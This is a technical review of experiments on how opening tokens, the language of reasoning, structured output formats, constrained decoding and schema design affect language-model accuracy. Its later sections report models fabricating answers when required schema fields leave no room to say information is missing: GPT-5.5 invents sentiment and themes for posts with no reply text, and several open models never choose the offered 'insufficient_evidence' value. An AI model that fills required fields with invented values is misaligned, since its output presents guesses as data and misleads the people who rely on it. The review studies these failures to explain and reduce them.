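In mathematics, the effect of the first token depends on whether it starts the reasoning or the answer. Wang and Zhou (2024) showed this with base models in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They gave a model a question in a plain "Q:" and "A:" format, forced each of its ten most probable first tokens, and completed each response with greedy decoding.

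One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. Greedy decoding produced only the wrong answer, 60 dollars. Starting with the tenth most likely first token led to "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses by", followed by some working and the correct answer, 64 dollars. The model could already solve the problem, but not when it started with its most likely first token.

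To choose among the ten responses without knowing the answer, Wang and Zhou looked at the tokens of the final answer and averaged the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answer tokens. The gap was 0.029 for the wrong answer in the example and 0.994 for the right one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing mainly by this gap raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% for Google's PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B. The method uses the rise in confidence that harms calibration in Fu and colleagues' tests. A large gap is a good sign that the response contains reasoning, and for these models reasoning was much more accurate than an immediate answer.

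Choosing the response with the highest overall probability lowered accuracy. On the first 100 problems, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when the researchers picked the most probable of the ten responses, and 72% when they picked the one with the largest gap. Ordinary sampling helped less than choosing by the gap, because the model kept starting with a direct answer.

The same method helped with questions that depend on recall. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM-2 Large answered "odd" under greedy decoding, but with a different first token it wrote "1964, an even year". On a set of these questions about celebrities, accuracy rose from 57% to 95%. The model had stored many of the birth years but could use them reliably only after writing them down.

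Instruction-tuned models usually start by reasoning anyway, and the choice of first word then matters much less. Kim and No tested nine combinations of model and test, forcing the response to start with each of the 20 most probable first tokens. In every combination, the top token was at least a thousand times as probable as the 20th, but accuracy differed by at most 6.3 points between them.

| Model and test | Top token's probability | Ratio of top to 20th | Accuracy, top token | Accuracy, 20th token |
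|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, GSM8K | 99.5% | 3.1 million | 96.66% | 96.63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 77.3% | 14 million | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, GSM8K | 97.4% | 260,000 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath-Easy | 71.1% | 1,100 | 43.11% | 36.99% |

Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell by only about six points, which is tiny compared with the change in probability, but its share of wrong answers nearly tripled, from 3.6% to 9.9%. A developer with a nearly perfect system would notice that increase.

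The base version of Gemma4-31B was more sensitive. Its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the first token to 55.30% with the 20th. Its probabilities were less concentrated and better predicted which openings would succeed. This may be because a base model's likely openings include direct answers as well as introductory words, as in Wang and Zhou's examples.

Kim and No also used unusual openings in training. In the reinforcement learning they studied, a model attempts each problem several times and an automatic checker scores the results. They spread the attempts over four first tokens, chosen at random from the 20 most probable, so that the model would try more varied solutions. Across three models, each trained three times, this raised average accuracy on four competition mathematics tests by 3.1 to 5.1 points compared with the standard method. They imposed no opening when they tested the trained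 models.

In these experiments, the model can still reason after the forced word. Other openings make it skip the reasoning, and *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that this can work well if the model gets several attempts.

### The language of the reasoning

Even an opening that leaves room for reasoning can make the model reason in a way it is less good at. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, using six open reasoning models that often reason in English or Chinese even when the user asks for another language. When the researchers told a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to reason in French, it nearly always reasoned in English. Users who can't read English then can't check its reasoning.

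The researchers began the model's reasoning with the sentence "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into the language named. They compared this with an ordinary instruction to reason in the same language. They used 370 questions in 11 languages from the AIME mathematics competition, the GPQA science questions and MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Right language, instruction only | Right language, forced opening | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, forced opening |
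|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 7B, AIME | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| R1 distilled, 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1 distilled, 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B, GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test. The exception was the larger R1 model on MGSM, where it already used the right language 94% of the time, so the opening could change little.

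The forced sentence contains no answer and doesn't shorten the reasoning, so committing to an answer early can't explain the loss of accuracy. The loss probably comes from the language itself. Reasoning in English gave higher accuracy even for questions in other languages, and the advantage was especially clear with the forced openings. A word such as "Initially" changes one token and lets the model solve the problem much as it normally would, while a sentence in Thai or Swahili affects every later step.

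The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that the loss shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, the distilled R1 models lost 9.1 points at 7 billion parameters, 12.8 at 14 billion and 8.5 at 32 billion. The larger Skywork model lost more points than the smaller one on both AIME and GPQA.

Qi, Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the 7-billion-parameter R1 model to reason in Japanese, Thai and Telugu, using 100 or 250 worked mathematics solutions per language. Even 100 examples made it use the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

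## Experiments on structured formats and accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the argument over whether JSON makes language models less accurate. It compared answers in free text with answers in JSON, XML and YAML, and found that models reasoned worse in the structured formats, with larger losses under stricter rules. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, on the website of dottxt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON prompts did not match, so a worse prompt could have caused a loss that Tam and colleagues attributed to the format.

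Later experiments have tested three explanations for why structured formats can reduce accuracy. The request for a format may change how the model writes, the decoder may make the model produce tokens it otherwise would not, or the format may leave too little room to reason. All three happen, and their relative effects vary by model. Most of the largest losses occur when a format cuts the reasoning short. Most newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy if the schema is short and lets them reason first.

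### Separating the request from the decoder

Lee and colleagues ran each problem in three main conditions. In the first, the model answered in free text, with no mention of a format. In the second, the prompt described the format and gave examples, but decoding was unconstrained. The third used the same prompt with constrained decoding. Any drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is the effect of requesting the format, and any further drop in the third is the effect of constrained decoding.

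Researchers tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The structured formats had a section for reasoning followed by a section for the answer. For the six open models, 39 of the 72 combinations of model, test and format showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of the 39, accuracy fell even when the prompt only asked for the format. Enforcing the format during decoding contributed to the effect in 15 and was the only cause in three. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

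The decoder's effect was larger than these averages when models answered mathematics problems in JSON. There, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when asked for JSON and another 4.3 when the decoder enforced it. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 10.9 points respectively. The request is the larger cause overall, but a better decoder could still help some models noticeably.

Asking for a structured format seems to reduce accuracy mainly by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the structured responses were shorter than the same model's free-text response to the same question. When the two were about equally long, the model rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. When the structured response was much shorter or much longer, more than 40% of the right answers became wrong. The pattern was nearly identical with and without constrained decoding.

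A format can also improve how a response begins. On the logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano often started its free-text responses with a table and filled it in before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread to later entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, the model started with a reasoning field instead, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points.

The closed models did better. When asked for a format, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average than in free text, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON didn't lower the scores of Claude or Grok either. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the closed models did better because of training on structured output or for some other reason. Four models from three companies are also a small sample.

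GPT-5.4-nano was the exception under enforcement. It handled enforced JSON well, but enforced XML cut its accuracy in mathematics by 59.4 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. With the same prompt and constraint, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other formats.

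Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even when the output broke the format. Their first scoring program missed many correct mathematical answers inside markup, and replacing it with a language model as judge reduced the average accuracy loss in mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs in the open models from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy under this lenient scoring fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. For a developer whose software rejects malformed output, the same results would be a large improvement.

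### Matched prompts and stricter scoring

Nguyen and colleagues used the stricter kind of scoring, and their results favour the decoder. To test their theorem that masking can't make a permitted correct answer less likely, they used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and kept the prompt and the accepted format the same with and without the constraint. They distinguished three kinds of constraint:

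- A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as a JSON object with an answer field that may contain any text.
- A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, such as a negative number of apples.
- A reasoning constraint dictates part of the working.

Format and validity constraints together raised or matched average accuracy in every model. The largest gain from validity constraints was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B on a task that involves giving the last letters of four names. The model first reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. Its accuracy was 53.6% when only the JSON structure was enforced and rose to 71.0% when the answer also had to contain exactly four letters.

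The models' outputs show that such gains come from correcting answers the model had worked out but copied badly. For the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one response correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then gave the answer as "oya". The validity constraint stops the model from closing the answer after three letters, so the model adds the missing "a". In other cases, the constraint removed an extra letter or the spaces between letters. This benefits users, but it requires knowing something about the answer in advance, and it provides little evidence about whether enforcing JSON affects the reasoning.

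Most of the gains from format constraints come from strict scoring, which marks an answer wrong if it doesn't parse. On school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when asked for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it, because almost none of its unconstrained output parsed. The constraint raised Qwen3-8B's score from 56.7% to 90.9% by fixing the format of its answers, without changing its mathematical accuracy. Only 62.6% of its unconstrained outputs parsed, and about 91% of those were correct, which matches its score under the constraint.

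In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested a constraint that conflicted with the prompt. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder allowed only other words, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points in the four models tested, even though a suitable word was always available.

Forcing the response to start with "Let's think step by step" generally improved accuracy on school and competition mathematics, but Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 6.6 points on the 2026 AIME competition.

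### A model that lost 25 points to the decoder

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. Verma had three models answer 200 school mathematics problems in free text, in JSON requested in the prompt, and in JSON enforced by the decoder, with five random seeds per condition.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Effect of enforcement |
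|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | −1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | −25.3 points |

Requesting JSON improved accuracy for two of the models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. The loss of 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B is two or three problems in 200, and Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy. The claim that the decoder causes the loss therefore depends mostly on the result for Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect is far too large to be chance.

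Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and problems. Lee and colleagues tested no Llama model. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, but on math problems of different difficulty. On the competition problems used by Lee and colleagues, requesting JSON lowered the model's accuracy by 9.1 points, and enforcing JSON lowered it by another 6.5. School problems require less reasoning, so a format that shortens the reasoning probably does less harm there.

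Scoring explains another part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested the similar Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, and its accuracy rose from 42.1% when JSON was requested to 71.8% when it was enforced. Only 58.7% of the requested JSON had parsed. In Verma's test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.5% before enforcement, so there were few malformed answers for the decoder to fix. But with enforcement, this newer model scored 55.2%, below the older model's 71.8%, so something besides scoring must have lowered its accuracy.

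The schema could explain Llama's result. Nguyen and colleagues used one text field for reasoning followed by one for the answer. Verma's chapter on the experiment doesn't include its schema, but Qwen3-8B's score of 93.9% suggests that it left room for working. Even so, Llama may have stopped its working early. A JSON text field can't contain an ordinary line break, only an escape code for one, so Llama may have ended the field where it would otherwise have started a new line. Long outputs may also have hit a length limit. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its reasoning mode was on and the limit cut off its responses. Comparing the lengths of Llama's responses with and without enforcement would help to test both explanations.

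Constraints do not seem to lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in general. Verma also tested it on function calls, where the model chooses a function and fills in its arguments, and it scored 55.5% with and without an enforced schema. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that take orders, found a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 31.7% with a prompt alone and 36.0% with a schema, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the other three models changed by at most two points. Orders and function calls are short and need little reasoning, so the 25-point loss is probably specific to longer reasoning inside JSON.

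Commercial APIs make it harder to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of constrained decoding, because the model can also read the schema. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) asked models to sort 48 workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil" and "varek". The system prompt defined the categories correctly, but the schema's field descriptions gave the definitions in the wrong order. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 73.3% for GPT-5.5. Token masking alone could not have caused these drops, because all four names remained allowed. Turning on a schema in such a system therefore changes both the allowed tokens and the model's instructions.

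### Large schemas and forced function calls

The amount of structure matters as well as its presence. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics set, with four schemas of increasing size. The smallest had only an answer field. The largest, whose description took 1,774 characters, had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, a list of steps with a check of each, and the answer. Fan requested these schemas in the prompt but didn't enforce them during decoding.

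| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Largest schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A single reasoning field barely lowered accuracy, but the largest schema lowered it by 14 to 31 points in three of the four models. This helps reconcile Fan's results with those of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5 with much simpler schemas. Sonnet's score of 93.0% is uncertain because two later runs with the same schema gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to the provider's service, since results in the other conditions stayed stable.

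Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. But most of Haiku's loss in accuracy came from responses being cut off at the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its responses in the largest schema were cut off, and it scored 52.5%, compared with 88.7% in free text. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought its score back to 84.0%. Researchers measuring a format's effect on accuracy should first check for responses that were cut off.

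None of GPT-4o-mini's responses reached the limit, and a higher limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. When Fan asked it for the same analysis in ordinary prose, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 53.7%. Using JSON for the analysis lowered it further, to 34.3%. So the longer instructions caused about a third of the loss and the format caused the rest. This is fairly good evidence that formatting and reasoning compete in some way, though it doesn't show that they compete for capacity.

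Function calling is a common way to get structured output from a commercial model. The developer describes a function, and the model returns arguments for it, usually as JSON. The developer can also force the model to respond with a call. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to respond this way, it solved only 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text and 51% in a mode that required valid JSON but no particular fields. The forced responses contained only arguments, with no reasoning before them. Their median length was 328 tokens, less than half that of the free-text responses.

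When Fan made the function optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o usually wrote out its reasoning and made the call in the same response, and also scored 57%. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% in a two-step version that let it reason before the call. It could therefore solve many of the problems it failed when the call was forced. The 10% figure comes from an older, small model on hard problems, so current models might not fall as far.

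Fan's evidence that requiring JSON reduces accuracy is weaker for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems in free text and 91.0% when it had to use JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before its visible reply, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

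### Small models and valid but wrong output

Small models have more trouble with formats, and a schema can hide their mistakes. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple tasks such as two-step arithmetic and tracking an object. The study compared requesting JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had only an answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

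Most of this loss disappears under strict scoring, which counts invalid JSON as wrong. Accuracy was then 12.0% when JSON was requested and 11.0% when it was enforced. But enforcement raised the share of responses that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. These errors are harder to catch, because a program can detect malformed JSON and ask the model to try again, but a format check will accept a valid object with a wrong value. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under enforcement because it had been so poor at producing JSON on request.

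Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into function calls. The model got 91.5% of the calls right with a prompt alone but only 48.0% with an enforced schema, although every output was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model booked 180 minutes.

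Masking alone should not have caused the calendar result, because it doesn't change greedy output that the constraint already allows. The two conditions must have differed in some other way. For example, the decoder may have been stricter than the program that checked the results. JSON allows fields in any order and with any spacing, but many constrained decoders permit only one order, so they can block output that a checker would accept. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran the constrained decoding. The calendar result is a good reason to test a whole system before using it, but it doesn't show how much schemas reduce small models' accuracy in general.

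Constraints can also sharply raise or lower the accuracy of larger models. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested how well 21 models put supplied information, such as a customer's order, into JSON. Most scored about the same with and without a constraint that required valid JSON. But with the constraint, first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0% for Hermes-4-405B and rose from 0% to 75.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These percentages are rough because the test had only four tasks. Each model repeated them ten times with almost no randomness, so a problem with one task could change a score by 25 points.

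### Why the order of the fields matters

Software that reads JSON usually ignores the order of its fields, but a model has to write them one after another. Suppose a schema for the question about whether 91 is prime has two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Two possible outputs are:

```
{"reasoning": "91 = 7 × 13, so it has other factors.", "is_prime": false}

{"is_prime": true, "reasoning": "2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91, so it is prime."}
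```

Both schemas contain the same fields and produce equally valid JSON, but in a different order. In the first output, the model draws its reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and then its answer $a$ from $p(a \mid x, r)$. In the second, it draws the answer from $p(a \mid x)$ and then the reasoning from $p(r \mid x, a)$, so the reasoning can't change the answer.

Lin tested part of this idea by adding a required reasoning field before the label in the message-sorting task, while keeping the category definitions in the schema.

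| Model | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning mode | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning mode | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7% | 99.2% |

The last row is surprising because Sonnet could already reason before replying in that mode. Lin takes this result as a sign that the field did more than provide extra computation, perhaps by making the model apply the definitions. Alternatively, Sonnet may have done little reasoning because the task looked easy. The test had only 48 messages, but the gains were large and each condition ran five times.

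Fan's two smallest schemas allow a similar comparison on harder problems. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. The other three models did almost as well with the answer field alone, and Haiku did slightly better with it than in free text. These three models may have written their working before the JSON, because the schema was only requested in the prompt. A decoder that enforced the schema would have prevented that. Their scores therefore don't show that they could solve competition problems without any working.

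Neither experiment tested a reasoning field placed after the answer, which might also have helped a little, for instance by making the task clearer. A large benefit is unlikely because the model would generate the answer before the reasoning. The easiest precaution is to put the reasoning field first in the schema and check that the software preserves that order when it builds the constraint.

### Reasoning first and formatting second

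A developer can also keep the reasoning out of the JSON by using two calls. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free text, with no mention of the format in the prompt, and then convert its answer in a second call. Compared with doing both in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and significantly reduced it in two. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B scored 7 points below its free-text score with one call and 2 points above it with two. Some two-call results were well above free text, so the second call must sometimes have corrected an answer or put it into a form that the scoring program could read.

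Switching on the model's reasoning mode gave larger but less reliable gains, improving 43 of the 72 combinations and worsening 11. The model had access to the format while it reasoned, but its reasoning hardly mentioned it, and the length of the reasoning depended mostly on the question.

Reasoning beforehand didn't help with writing tasks, but writing the text before formatting it did. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a judge's rating of their quality fell by 6.8 points. The drop was 8.4 points with the reasoning mode on, but only 0.5 with the mode off and two calls, one to write the text and another to format it. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse.

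Fan had models reason and then format their answer within a single response. This raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. In free text, they scored 89.0% and 59.6%. In a small test by Ray, four models had 40.7% accuracy when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards, 36.5% with a schema for a short rationale and an answer, and 26.8% with a schema for only an answer.

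A decoder can make the switch automatically, as CRANE does with its opening marker. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a trigger token in the same way. The trigger can be the token that would normally end the response, so the model finishes its working and then has to add a JSON answer. Their later study of constraints compared this method with reasoning inside a JSON field, with format and validity constraints in both cases:

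| Model | School mathematics, reasoning inside JSON | School mathematics, reasoning before JSON | Last letters, reasoning inside JSON | Last letters, reasoning before JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

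Stronger models lost little accuracy by reasoning inside JSON, and Qwen3-8B did better that way on the last-letter task. But Llama 3 8B almost completely failed that task inside JSON, despite having a field for its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt. Their data can't confirm or rule this out for Llama, because its unconstrained JSON scored 0% under strict scoring, leaving no usable baseline for judging the decoder.

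Switching within one response added fewer than 15 tokens in these tests, while a second call nearly doubled the token count. The conversion can also lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B convert its answers to logic puzzles into LaTeX. Its accuracy was 36.3 points below free text when the prompt contained only the formal grammar, but 4.5 points above when the prompt contained examples instead.

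## Experiments on required fields and invented answers

A required field can make a model invent an answer when the input doesn't contain one. Suppose a support ticket has no transcript of the customer's call, but the schema requires a sentiment value of "positive", "neutral" or "negative". In free text, the model could begin with "There is no" and say that the transcript is missing. Constrained decoding blocks that beginning, so the model has to pick one of the three values.

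A model can still write "not available" in a required field that accepts any text. If the developer only requests the schema in the prompt, no token is blocked, so a model that invents a value is following the request.

### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested thirteen models: nine open ones with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters, GPT-5.5, and three Claude models. The main inputs were 40 invented social media posts with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one example) but no reply text. Usman asked how people were reacting, in three formats:

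1. Prose of two to four sentences.
2. A JSON schema in which every field had an escape value, meaning a value that stands for "no answer". It was "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists and null for text and arrays.
3. A JSON schema without escape values. It required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The prompt asked for the schemas, but no decoder enforced them. Usman counted a response as a fabrication if it made any concrete claim about the reaction. A program checked the JSON, and another language model judged the prose. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, except Opus's percentages for the JSON formats, which come from 53 trials each.

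| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in 1 of 40 trials when it responded in prose. When it had to fill in required fields, it never fabricated if the fields allowed escape values, which let it indicate that it couldn't answer, but it fabricated in all 40 trials without them. In one response, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The input was the same each time, so the change in format must have caused the difference.

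No other model reversed so completely. Eight of the nine open models already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a schema had little room to raise the rate. Haiku's fabrication rate fell to zero because in all 40 trials it refused in prose instead of filling in the schema. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. An enforced schema would have blocked those refusals, but Usman didn't test the Claude models with one.

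A written instruction not to guess often failed too. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. The instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose on an earlier version of the task. With required fields and no escape values, it had no effect on four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, which stayed at 100%. Opus mostly avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. Phi-4 went from 100% to zero by putting null in every field, which an enforced schema would also have blocked. With ten trials per model, the test could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as in prose.

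### Closed lists and free-text fields

Usman repeated the test with 20 support tickets that gave details such as priority and previous contacts, but had "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing in prose or with escape values, and fabricated in every trial without them. The results for the individual fields show where:

| Required field | Type | Trials with an invented value |
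|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | Array | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available", which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it quotes customers it never heard. In the sentiment field, it reported that the customer was "frustrated" when a ticket had high priority and three previous contacts. That is a reasonable guess, but the record doesn't mark it as one. The difference fits the explanation that the model invents answers where a field leaves no room to say that information is missing. But a mood is also easier to guess than someone's exact words. Asking for the sentiment in a free-text field would have separated the two explanations.

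Placeholders raise the same difficulty. When the information for a required field is missing, *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, requires models to enter "#" in a text field or choose the first value in a fixed list of options. Software can find every "#" later, but if the first option is "positive", it can't tell whether the model found that value in the image or chose it by default.

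None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets. Without escape values, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose in all 20 trials, while Opus returned a JSON object of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so they were not just refusing the schema.

Sonnet's result is surprising because it had fabricated answers in 90% of trials with the posts. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing one person's words more than describing a crowd's mood. Another possible reason is that the transcript is marked as missing in the tickets, while the posts have no note about the missing replies. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are poor at detecting omitted text and do substantially better when a placeholder marks the gap.

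### How far the results generalise

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in all 40 trials, so its true rate on similar posts is probably above 91%. That estimate accounts only for chance variation between trials. Usman generated the inputs from templates, in English, on two subjects, and made every test input unanswerable. The commercial models ran through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions.

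The number of invented values in a real system also depends on how often the answer is missing. If 2% of tickets lack a transcript and the model always invents a sentiment for them, 2% of the sentiment values are invented. *PhantomFill* is good evidence that a format can cause fabrication in a strong model, but it can't show how common the problem is.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice schema when given empty input, despite being told to leave the default values. The developer could not reproduce this through the API.

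### When the source contains the answer

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on the more ordinary task of extracting values that the source does contain. They used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on text from scanned documents and 115 on meeting transcripts. Every model produced JSON that fitted the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right overall. The best scores were 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings.

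Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap between valid JSON and correct values, which Singh and colleagues describe as hallucination. A value had to match the reference exactly, so "First of December" was marked wrong when the reference was "December 1st", and a correct list in a different order also lost points. Other errors were real, such as changing a target market of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35".

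The models saw the schema in the prompt throughout. For three of them, the researchers also enforced it on the meeting transcripts. Responses that broke the schema scored zero, so dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid responses gives a rough accuracy for valid responses alone:

| Model | Valid JSON, requested | Valid JSON, enforced | Correct values, requested | Correct values, enforced | Accuracy when valid, requested | Accuracy when valid, enforced |
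|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points, almost entirely because it changed how many responses were valid. Accuracy among valid responses barely changed.

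This doesn't contradict *PhantomFill*. Where the source contains an answer, blocking "not stated" removes only a wrong response. The comparisons also differ, since GPT-5.5's reversal came from replacing prose with a requested schema, while Singh and colleagues compared a requested schema with an enforced one. Usman also compared requested and enforced schemas, using five open models, and found almost no change there either. The models fabricated answers in 100% of trials with the requested schema and 98% to 100% with the enforced one.

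Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, found a larger effect of enforcement on long documents. Across six commercial models, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% when the providers' enforcement modes were on. This was a drop of 30 valid outputs, 26 of which were lost because every provider's enforcement mode rejected a résumé schema outright. Ferguson and colleagues instead suggest that enforcement stops a model from skipping a difficult field or writing null.

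### Whether models use the chance to abstain

Adding escape values solved the problem for GPT-5.5, but not for most of the other models. In Usman's enforced test, five open models could choose "insufficient_evidence" or null. In 200 trials, they never chose either for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, and chose one 12 times for how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape value when using it would mean not giving an answer. They may also have treated thousands of likes as evidence of approval. Each of the five had fabricated information in at least 82% of its prose answers, so the schema may have contributed little to the fabrication.

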